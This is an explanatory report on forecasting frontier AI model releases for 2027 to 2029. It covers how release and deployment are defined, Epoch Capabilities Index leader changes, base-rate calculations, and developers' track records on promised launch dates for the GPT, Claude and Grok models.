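# Forecasts of frontier AI model releases in 2027 to 2029: their evidence and track record

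## What a release forecast claims and how a model reaches release

A release forecast gives a date, or a probability for a date, on which an artificial intelligence model will come into use. Most such forecasts concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable available when they are released. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok), which Elon Musk's SpaceX bought in February 2026. Dates for their next models come from company executives, volunteers on forecasting websites, betting markets and researchers who project future chip supply. Many of those dates now fall between 2027 and 2029.

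To judge a release forecast, a reader has to know which model counts, what counts as release, and when the deadline falls. The forecast "a frontier model will be deployed by 2028" does not define "frontier model" or "deployed", and "by 2028" could mean by the first day of that year or the last.

### Which model counts

The loosest reading of the sentence is that some new leading model appears, from any company and under any name. A slightly stricter version names the company. One example is the tiny play-money market *Will OpenAI announce a new GPT-5-level model before 1 July 2026?*, which stood at 86% in December 2025. Any new model that OpenAI placed in the GPT-5 family or a later generation would have counted as a yes, even a minor update.

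A claim about a named model, such as GPT-7 or Grok 5, is harder to satisfy. In November 2025, 17 people on Metaculus, a website where volunteers submit forecasts, gave GPT-6 a 25% chance of release by 27 October 2026, according to a list of related forecasts beside a question by the user H559 (2023). Their probability for 1 July 2026 was therefore at most 25%, compared with 86% for any GPT-5-level model by the same day. Most of this gap probably comes from requiring a specific name, but the comparison is rough because the two crowds were small and different, and one question concerned an announcement while the other concerned a release.

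For example, suppose that five companies each have an independent 70% chance of releasing a new leading model before some date. The broad claim that at least one will succeed then has a 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%, chance of being true. The chance for one particular company is 70%, and if there is a 60% chance that it gives the model the expected name, the named claim has a 42% chance of being true. But the companies' outcomes are unlikely to be fully independent, since a chip shortage or a government order could stop all five at once. A 10% chance of such a halt would lower the chance of the broad claim to about 90% and that of the named claim to about 38%.

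Names are also a marketing decision. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, and anyone forecasting GPT-7 has to guess how many more decimal versions will come first. The expected name doesn't guarantee a leading model either. *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (IBTimes UK) reports that Musk conceded on 10 November 2026 that his forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so a bet on the name "Grok 4.8" could pay out without any advance at the frontier.

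The remaining kind of claim sets a threshold for the model itself, either an amount of training compute or an ability. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers). For example, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether a model trained with at least 10²⁷ FLOP will appear before 1 June 2027. When the question opened in September 2025, the known model with the most training compute was Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half the threshold.

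How much a release forecast claims depends on the compute threshold it sets. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the compute behind published models, dates the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025 and extrapolates to around 30 such models, so a claim at that level is now trivial. A Metaculus page by Tamay (2022), *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4*, includes a much higher threshold. It puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and carries a forecast by 21 people for the release of a model with 10,000 times as much, or 2.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 420 times the Grok 4 estimate. In November 2025 their middle date for that release was 31 May 2029.

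A compute claim and the broad claim can also have different outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the technology, says recent gains have come increasingly from the later phases of training and from extra computation while the model is in use. New leading models can therefore keep appearing while the largest training run grows slowly. A large training run could also satisfy the RAND question without producing a new leading general model, because the question's rules would count a model for images or biology. Companies often keep their training compute secret. If the developer publishes no figure, the RAND administrators wait for Epoch AI's estimate and then date the resolution to the model's publication, which may have been long before.

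An ability claim has a different weakness because checking it requires a test, a score and agreed test conditions. Musk predicted that Grok 5 "should exceed Opus 5.5" within "2 or 3 months", but the quoted prediction doesn't name a test. IBTimes UK quotes scores of 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 benchmark, but Anthropic's published comparison used different effort settings for the two models. Musk's prediction covers both the release of a named model and its ability, so it could be half right if Grok 5 arrived on time but lost the comparison.

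### From chips to public access

A model passes through roughly the same stages at every large developer, though the stages overlap and some models never reach the last ones.

A developer first needs chips in a building with electrical power. On 31 October 2026 Musk described two new halls at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data-centre site. Tesla Mag's *Un stand de tir et un entrepôt de Spam* reports that one was to hold 220,000 Nvidia processors for training and start in late November, and the other about 200,000 for inference, the running of finished models for users, and start in December. Both dates are targets from posts on X, and no company document supports them. The chips, the power supply or the network can be late, and the network is much more elaborate in a training hall. Dates also depend on financing. On 26 October SpaceX reported a lease of about $40 billion for further servers, with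 the first deliveries due only in the first half of 2027.

Next comes pretraining, in which the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Workers must first collect, filter and de-duplicate the data, which can take a lot of labour. New restrictions on data or chips affect this stage most, and a technical fault during a run can delay it by days or more.

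Later training, or post-training, turns the raw model into a useful one. Developers show it worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) and reward good outputs (reinforcement learning). They alternate training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so the stage has no fixed length. Grok 4.8 was at this stage in November 2026. Musk wrote that pretraining was over but that the fine-tuning data had needed "a lot of cleanup", and that a complete rewrite of the reinforcement-learning and inference software "took some extra time", according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*. An announcement that pretraining has finished is therefore weak evidence of when a model will be released.

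Internal use begins when the developer's own staff work with the model before, or without, any release. This can happen before development is finished. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its staff used a Mythos model widely while it was still in the later stages of development. Definitions vary. That paper's definition covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, even if outsiders also have access to it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) counts only models available exclusively to the developing organisation. The private test of Grok 4.5 described in Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* was partly internal and partly external, because SpaceX owns xAI while Tesla is a separate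 company.

Security work or a risk review can delay internal use. A more serious problem for forecasters is that a developer may use a model internally but never release it to the public, however good it is. Stix and colleagues argue that companies have commercial reasons to keep their best systems to themselves, possibly for the systems' whole working life.

Independent evaluators also test models for dangerous capabilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the time evaluators get before release ranges from none to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer tests are more reliable, but they occupy the developer's staff and can delay the release. An alarming result can delay it much longer, because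 the model may have to return to the later stages of training.

In a restricted release, only organisations chosen by the developer can use the model. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 for general users and Claude Mythos 5.2, which requires verification for specialised cybersecurity and biomedical work. Vetting takes time, and the developer may wait for the chosen users to protect themselves before it releases the model more widely. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this as a race. The head start is useful only if the chosen defenders install their protection before the public release and before attackers obtain a comparable model elsewhere. The developer therefore has more reason to extend the restricted period when defenders are slow, and less when attackers are fast.

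General release means that the public can use the model, free or paid, through an app or a programming interface. GPT-6.2 Astra reached this stage on 17 November 2026, when OpenAI opened it to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls it the company's "new frontier model". By this stage the developer needs a finished product around the model, including content filters, and enough inference chips to meet demand. Competition can bring the date forward. According to the play-money market's background note, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ahead of its late-December schedule because of Google's Gemini 3.

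To release an open model, the developer must also publish its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so that anyone can download and run them. The developer cannot recall the file once others have copied it, which gives a cautious developer a reason to wait. Commey adds that a person needs both the file and suitable hardware to use a very large model such as Kimi K3. A closed model can be released without ever becoming downloadable, and Metaculus has separate questions on when a model of a given size will be "released" and when it will be "downloadable by the general public", the latter in *When will an AI model trained with the following orders of magnitude* (2024).

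### One model, three deployment dates

The developer of Heron, a hypothetical model, finishes pretraining in June 2027. Staff start using Heron on 4 October, outside evaluators examine it in November, forty chosen companies get access on 13 December, and the public gets access on 20 March 2028.

| What counts as deployment | Date | Before 1 January 2028? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 4 October 2027 | Yes |
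| Restricted release | 13 December 2027 | Yes |
| General release | 20 March 2028 | No |

The first and last dates are 168 days apart, even though everyone agrees about every event. Two forecasters with identical beliefs about the developer's schedule could give Heron a 90% and a 30% chance of deployment in 2027 if they count different events as deployment.

The ambiguity remains in law. California's Senate Bill 53, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Heron's deployment date in California would be 13 December, because neither the staff's use in October nor the evaluators' tests count. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that most would allow a reading of "deploy" wider than public release,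 and that some explicitly include internal use.

The same Californian law defines a frontier model as any general-purpose model trained on broad data using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later training. Models well behind the best can meet this definition.

### Medians, quartiles, base rates and slips

A forecaster who is unsure of a release date can spread the probability over many dates. For example, they might give Heron's general release a 25% chance by 1 December 2027, 50% by 1 March 2028 and 75% by 1 September 2028, which leaves a 25% chance that it comes later or never. The middle date is the median, and the other two are the lower and upper quartiles. Quoting only the median would hide the nine-month spread between the quartiles.

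The GPT-6 forecast of November 2025 had a median of 27 May 2027, with quartiles at 27 October 2026 and 16 November 2027. A month earlier, the median for the question by exmateriae (2025), *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?*, was 9 March 2027, 79 days sooner. With 16 or 17 participants, a few revised forecasts can move the median that far.

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. If 10 earlier models went through a restricted release and 7 of them reached the public within 180 days, the base rate is 70%, a reasonable starting estimate for Heron on 13 December. The rate depends on which cases count as comparable. If only 4 of the 10 had raised safety concerns like Heron's, and only 1 of those 4 came out in time, the rate is 25%, based on very little data. Open cases, which are unreleased models whose final outcome is unknown, don't yet count as either releases or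 failures. If two more models had entered restricted release 60 days ago, counting them as failures would wrongly lower the rate from 7 out of 10 to 7 out of 12, or 58%.

Slip is the number of days between a promised date and the actual release, and is negative if the release came early. The slip ratio divides slip by the length of notice the developer gave. If Heron's developer had promised it for 1 February 2028, the general release on 20 March would be a slip of 48 days. The slip would be −50 days if measured to the restricted release, and the developer could claim to have beaten its deadline. Vague promises also make slip ambiguous. Musk's "2 or 3 months" for Grok 5, counted from 10 November 2026, ends on 10 January or 10 February 2027, so the choice of endpoint changes any eventual slip by 31 days.

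## The release record: how often new leading models have appeared

The loosest kind of release forecast predicts only that some company will release a new leading model before a given date. It also has the most past cases to check against, but counting them requires deciding which model led on each day. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' overlapping results and gives more weight to the more informative benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

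### Seventeen changes of leader

In July 2026 Epoch AI listed the models that had beaten every earlier model when they came out. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. From then to June 2026, 17 models, including Claude 3 Opus, took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The table shows the series in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, with days in the lead calculated from the release dates.

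| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.2 | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.5 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | OpenAI | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.6 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.0 | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 96 |
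| o1 | OpenAI | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 16 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 55 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 28 |
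| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 84 by 1 September |

The July and September lists both contain 17 leaders after GPT-4, but the September list adds Fable 5 and drops an earlier leader. The last leader on the July list was GPT-5.5 Pro. The lists differ because Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds models or benchmarks, which changes old scores. In June, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. A few weeks later the refitted index had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, and by September Fable 5 led again by 0.8.

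Gaps that small are well inside the margin of error. Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, about three points either way. The average step from one leader to the next is only 2.2 points. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that the steps now come faster but are smaller. The first two reasoning models in the table, o1-mini and o1, each added more than six points, while the seven changes of leader after GPT-5 added 1.8 on average. A stricter count could require each new leader to beat the last one counted by at least three points. Only eight models pass: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini, o1, o3, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro.

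No model took the lead in July or August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released that July, scored 1.4 and 0.9 points below Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, is the obvious eighteenth leader. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Greg Kamradt calling Astra "the best model we've ever tested". Kamradt's ARC Prize Foundation runs a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments.

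The order after that is disputed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on a coding benchmark by 69.9% to 65.5%, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led on business workflows. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. TMTPost's *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机* reports that an entrepreneur who tried GPT-6.2 Astra early found it worse than Claude Opus 5.5 in almost every important respect. The total number of lead changes by 1 December 2026 is 18 if only GPT-6 Astra took the lead, or 22 if Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra each also took it in turn. Over the 33 months since Claude 3 Opus, that is between 6.5 and 8 changes a year.

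### The chance of a year without a new leader

Seventeen changes in about 28 months is 7.3 a year. If changes occur independently and at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−λt). That gives a 0.07% chance of no change in a year and a 16% chance of none in three months, so the lack of changes in summer 2026 was not unusual.

The result depends on when the count starts. The 28-month window starts on the day Claude 3 Opus took the lead, which leaves out the 352 days before it. Counting from GPT-4's release gives 17 changes in 39.5 months, or 5.2 a year, and raises the chance of a year with no change to 0.6%. The rate is also only an estimate. If nothing is known about the rate beforehand and n past gaps total S days, a standard formula gives the chance that the next gap exceeds t days as (S/(S + t))ⁿ. The 16 completed gaps from Claude 3 Opus to Fable 5 total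 831 days, so the chance of a gap longer than a year is about 0.3%.

The rate has not been constant since March 2023. At a constant 7.3 changes a year, a gap as long as GPT-4's would have a chance of about 1 in 1,100. The rate looks fairly steady since February 2024. The first eight gaps in that period took 467 days and the next eight took 364, a difference that chance could easily produce. A model could still lead for as long as GPT-4 did if it arrived far enough ahead of the rest. Epoch finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a model would need to start roughly 14 points ahead of the trend to lead for a year, and the largest single step in the table is 6.6 points.

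The assumption that releases are independent is harder to defend. If they were independent random events, the gaps between them would have a standard deviation about equal to their average. The 16 gaps average 52 days with a standard deviation of only 25, which looks more like the result of product schedules than chance. Because the gaps are this regular, a long gap is less likely than the formula implies, as long as the companies keep releasing models.

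The companies also react to one another. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "code red" over rivals' releases before the early release of GPT-5.2, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025). Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released leading or near-leading models between 18 November and 11 December 2025. If competition speeds up releases, a slowdown at one company could slow the others too.

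OpenAI made 12 of the 17 leading models after GPT-4. Removing every OpenAI model from Epoch's September data still leaves 17 successive records by other developers, from Claude 3 Opus to Fable 5. Most of those models came out when an OpenAI model was already ahead. This suggests that a halt at one company would not stop new leaders from appearing, though it rests on the doubtful assumption that the other developers would have kept the same release dates without OpenAI to compete against.

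An industry-wide halt would make a year without a new leading model more likely. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an order, agreement or accident stops all leading releases for a year, and a 0.07% chance of a year without a new leader otherwise. The total chance is then 5% plus 95% of 0.07%, or about 5.1%. Almost all of that comes from the assumed 5%, which can't be estimated from the release record because the record contains no such halt. Live Science reports that AI executives have jointly called for a slowdown, so the probability of a halt should be set well above 0.07%.

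| Assumption | No new leader for 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change since Claude 3 Opus (7.3 a year) | 16% | 2.6% | 0.07% |
| Every change since GPT-4's release (5.2 a year) | 27% | 7% | 0.6% |
| Only steps of three points or more (3.4 a year) | 43% | 18% | 3% |
| 7.3 a year, with a 5% chance of a halt for the whole period | 20% | 7.5% | 5.1% |

### Two intervals and GPT-7

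There is far less evidence for forecasting GPT-7. GPT-5 came 877 days (about 29 months) after GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra came 392 days (about 13 months) after GPT-5. GPT-7 would arrive on 30 September 2027 if the next interval matches the shorter one, or on 27 January 2029 if it matches the longer one. If the interval instead shrinks again by the same proportion, the date would be 25 February 2027.

Two gaps, adding up to 1,269 days, give only a rough forecast for GPT-7. The formula for an unknown rate puts the median release date at 11 February 2028, with quartiles of 18 March 2027 and 23 February 2030. It gives only a 57% chance of a release in 2027, 2028 or 2029. It also gives a 17% chance of a release before the end of 2026, which looks far too high so soon after GPT-6.2 Astra. Adding the gap that began with GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, moves the median to April 2028 and narrows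 the range only slightly.

More intervals between whole-number versions would help only if each new number marked a similar advance. Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and found dramatic benchmark gains both times, though on different benchmarks, since no single measure covers the whole period. But much of the second gain came before GPT-5's release. OpenAI's o3-pro, released 58 days earlier, scored 147.5 on the ECI, and GPT-5 scored 150. GPT-5's estimated training compute was also only about three times GPT-4's. ECI scores then rose another 11.7 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, without a new whole number.

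OpenAI released six decimal versions, on average every 56 days, before GPT-6 Astra. Names are a marketing choice, so it could have called any of the six GPT-6, but it kept the number for a model that its *GPT-6 Astra* presents as "a new generation of intelligence". GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later, after OpenAI skipped GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. At one version every 75 days, OpenAI could release about five more in 2027 without using the number 7.

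### From finished training to release

Developers rarely disclose when a model finished training, so the wait between then and general release is hard to measure. GPT-4 is an exception. According to its system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, training ended in August 2022, between 195 and 225 days before the public release.

For later models the evidence is indirect. Epoch's July data lists o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. OpenAI therefore had a version good enough to present at least 117 days before the public could use o3, although it may have kept training the model in between.

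Anthropic puts a date in many of its model identifiers, and in 2025 these dates fell 0 to 23 days before release. The gap was longest for Claude Opus 4.5, which was dated 1 November and released on 24 November. It was 14 days for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8 days for Claude Opus 4. These gaps are at best a lower limit on the time between finishing a model and releasing it, because the date can come after the model was finished. Claude Sonnet 4.5's identifier has its release date, but outside evaluators had already tested the model by then.

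The evidence from 2026 comes mostly from people who had early access. Epoch's data includes "pre-release" versions of GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April. TMTPost reports that Dan Shipper, founder of the media company Every, said his team had tested GPT-6.2 Astra weeks before its release. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports, citing the model's system card, that OpenAI's staff also used it internally.

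Anthropic's Mythos models had a longer visible wait before general release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, when partner organisations were already using it to find software flaws. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. The gap was 40 to 69 days, depending on the April date, though Fable 5 may have been trained further in that time.

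A dated forecast depends heavily on the assumed wait between the end of training and release. For a general release before 1 January 2028, a model with a 210-day wait would have to finish training by early June 2027, while one with a 23-day wait could finish as late as 8 December. A model still in training in September 2027 would therefore miss the date under the first assumption but could still meet it under the second.

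Models that never reach the public don't appear in the record. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that independent testers could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it publicly. Epoch's July data lists an early Mythos Preview and Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician without an ECI score. The best model in existence has probably changed more often, and earlier, than the table shows.

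A model can also become unavailable after its release. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the US government forced Anthropic to make Fable 5 unavailable three days after it came out. Epoch's series still lists Fable 5 as the leading model from 9 June, so its time in the lead includes a period when the public couldn't use it.

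## Developers' promised dates and what happened to them

Companies sometimes announce when their next model will come out. To use a promise such as "by the end of the year", a forecaster needs to know how often companies keep such promises and how late the models tend to be when they don't. Both can be estimated from past promises, but the estimates vary a lot depending on which promises are counted.

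### Which promises count

The table below includes a promise if it meets four conditions:

- The developer or one of its executives made it in public.
- It concerned one particular general-purpose model, from a company that has built at least one frontier model.
- It gave a day, or a period with a definite last day, such as a month, a season or a year.
- The promised date had passed by 10 November 2026.

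Each model appears once, with its earliest known dated promise. Otherwise a company could miss one date, announce an easier one and get credit for keeping it. For example, The Decoder's *Elon Musk promises "world's most powerful AI by every metric by December"* (2024) reports that xAI had scheduled Grok 2 for May 2024 and that Musk moved it to August. The release table in systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)* puts the consumer launch on 13 August, which was 18 days early by the revised date but 74 days late by the original one.

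Each deadline is the last day of the period the developer named, counting 31 August as the end of summer. A test version counts as a general release if any member of the public could pay to use it.

| Model | Promise made | Promised for | General release | Slip (days) | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | March 2024 at the earliest | May 2024 | 13 Aug 2024 | 74 | at least 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20 Jun 2024 | End of 2024 | 4 Nov 2024 | −57 | −0.29 |
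| Claude 3.5 Opus | 20 Jun 2024 | End of 2024 | Cancelled | none | none |
| Grok 3 | 1 Jul 2024 | End of 2024 | 17 Feb 2025 | 48 | 0.26 |
| o3-mini | 20 Dec 2024 | End of January 2025 | 31 Jan 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | 31 Mar 2025 at the earliest | June 2025 | 5 Aug 2025 | 36 | at least 0.40 |
| Grok 3.5 | 29 Apr 2025 | Week of 5 May 2025 | Cancelled | none | none |
| GPT-5 | 18 Jun 2025 | Summer 2025 | 7 Aug 2025 | −24 | −0.32 |
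| Grok 5 | 7 Aug 2025 | End of 2025 | Open | at least 314 | at least 2.15 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 Jul 2026 | 9 Jul 2026 | 9 Jul 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 28 Jul 2026 | 7 Aug 2026 | 12 Aug 2026 | 5 | 0.50 |

Four of the 11 models (36%) came out on time or early and four (36%) came out late. Two (18%) never came out, and the outcome for one (9%) is still undecided. If the three unreleased models count as later than every released one, the median slip is 36 days.

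Eleven cases are too few for precise percentages, and the classification of a single case can change them noticeably. Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away*, reports a launch "around" 7 August, and the model appeared on 12 August. If "around" allows a week's tolerance, that release was on time, and the on-time share rises from 36% to 45%.

xAI made six of the 11 promises on the list and met only one on time, Grok 4.5. On 8 July 2026, PYMNTS reported Musk's statement that the public would get the model the next day (*SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model*, 2026), and Moon (2026) confirmed the rollout on 9 July in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. OpenAI and Anthropic together met three of their five dates. The difference between the companies could be due to chance, because if the four successes had fallen at random among the 11 promises,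 xAI would have had one or none of them about 20% of the time.

Developers also rarely promise dates for leading models. Of the 17 models that led the Epoch Capabilities Index after GPT-4, only GPT-5 appears in the table. For most of the others, the developer publicly promised no date or only a vague one. A developer's silence is therefore weak evidence that no leading model is coming.

### Grok 3 in full

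In early July 2024 Musk wrote that Grok 3 would arrive at the end of the year, after training on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Counting from 1 July, he made the promise 183 days before the 31 December deadline.

The chips were not yet in use when Musk wrote. The Decoder reports that xAI was moving from rented Oracle machines to its own data centre, and that training there began on about 22 July. Musk then said the site would train the world's most powerful AI "by December". This training target left little or no time for post-training and testing before the end of the year. In early January 2025, after the promised release date had passed, Musk announced that pretraining was complete.

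xAI presented Grok 3 on 17 February 2025 and began opening it to paying users of X, 48 days after the deadline. The slip ratio is 48 ÷ 183, or 0.26. In other words, the wait was about a quarter longer than Musk had said it would be.

Other defensible release dates for Grok 3 give different answers. xAI's announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), is dated 19 February and calls the model "an early preview". Epoch AI's *Grok 3* puts the release on 9 April, when xAI opened the model to outside developers.

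| Dates used | Slip (days) | Notice (days) | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise on 1 July, paying users on 17 February | 48 | 183 | 0.26 |
| Promise on 10 July, when The Decoder reported it | 48 | 174 | 0.28 |
| Promise on 1 July, xAI's announcement on 19 February | 50 | 183 | 0.27 |
| Promise on 1 July, Epoch AI's date of 9 April | 99 | 183 | 0.54 |

The uncertainty about the date of Musk's post barely changes the measured delay, but counting until developer access instead of the chatbot launch doubles it. A forecaster who compares promised dates for chatbot launches with release dates from a database of developer access would overstate every company's delay.

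### Cancelled and open models

Many informal track records include only released models, because the delay can't be measured for a model that never came out. Applying that rule to the 11 promises would remove Claude 3.5 Opus, Grok 3.5 and Grok 5. The share on time would rise from 36% to 50%, and the median delay would fall from 36 days to 2.5 days.

| Measure | All 11 promises | Only the 8 released models |
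|---|---|---|
| On time or early | 36% | 50% |
| Median slip | 36 days | 2.5 days |
| Median slip ratio | 0.4 to 0.5 | about 0.13 |

A median delay can include unreleased models because it depends only on the order of the delays. Grok 5's final delay is unknown, but it already exceeds 74 days, the longest delay among the released models, so it ranks above all of them. An average would require a final delay for every model, which cancelled models will never have.

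Claude 3.5 Opus shows how easily a cancellation can go unrecorded. When Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, it said that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Opus would follow later that year. In October it said Haiku would be out by the end of the month. Haiku came out on 4 November, four days after that date but 57 days before the end of the year. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still spoke of plans for it in November 2024. The next Opus released was Claude Opus 4, on 22 May 2025. If that counts as the promised model under a new name, it was 142 days late, a ratio of 0.73 to the 194 days between the announcement and the end of 2024.

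Elon Musk said in late April 2025 that subscribers would get a test version of Grok 3.5 the following week. xAI skipped that version and released Grok 4 on 9 July, about two months after the date Musk had given for Grok 3.5. Whether this counts as a cancellation or a delay depends on whether a forecast named Grok 3.5 or only xAI's next model.

Grok 5 has missed two dates. IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large* (2026) reproduces Musk's post of 7 August 2025 saying the model "will be out before the end of this year". By November 2025 he was aiming for the first quarter of 2026. Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen*, a Swedish report from the time of SpaceX's stock-market flotation in June 2026, noted that Musk had not given a launch date since. His next estimate, on 10 November 2026, was "2 or 3 months".

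If Grok 5 comes out at the end of those three months, on 10 February 2027, it will be 406 days later than originally promised, a slip ratio of 2.78. The new estimate could slip too. Slipping by Grok 3's ratio of 0.26 would move the release to about 6 March 2027, while slipping by Grok 5's own ratio so far, 2.15, would move it to late August. These dates are almost six months apart, and one earlier model is hardly enough evidence to choose between them.

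### Why the news makes the record look worse

News coverage biases the record in the opposite direction, because journalists are more likely to report a missed date than a kept one. Suppose companies keep 10 of 20 promises. If journalists write about nine of the broken promises and three of the kept ones, a record built from news articles will show that companies kept only 25% of their promises, rather than 50%.

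The press reported several delays for a single release, OpenAI's open-weight model, which was its first open language model since GPT-2. Sam Altman announced the model on 31 March 2025 (ASCII.jp, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* reports that OpenAI had planned to release it before the end of June, but on 10 June Altman said to expect it "later this summer but not June". He said the research team had done something unexpected that needed more time.

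Altman then said in July that OpenAI had planned to launch the model the following week but was postponing it for more safety tests. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* counted this as the second delay. Altman gave no new date, so The Decoder reasonably called the delay indefinite in *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). But the delay lasted less than four weeks. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reported the release on 5 August.

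The model came out 36 days after the June date but 26 days before the end of summer, so OpenAI kept its 10 June promise despite the second postponement. The table lists this as one late model. Giving each new promise its own row would produce one failure and one success, while counting headlines would produce two failures.

### Plans that companies never announced

Some well-known "delays" involve dates the company never publicly promised. Journalists got these dates from sources inside the company, so missing them is evidence about development, but not about whether the company keeps its word.

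Llama 4 Behemoth, Meta's largest model of 2025, is the clearest example of a planned model that never reached general release. Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had moved the model to June and then to "fall or later", after engineers struggled to improve it enough. He adds that Meta "has never publicly committed to a date". In April 2026 Meta moved on to a new series called Muse. DeepSeek never released its R2 model either. Reuters reported in February 2025 that the Chinese company had planned to release R2 in early May and wanted it out sooner. DeepSeek confirmed no date and went on to its V4 models.

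A company can also dispute a report of its release plans. The Verge wrote in October 2024 that OpenAI planned to launch a model known internally as Orion by December, and Altman called the story "fake news". OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, 58 days after the end of December, but it had publicly denied the reported plan.

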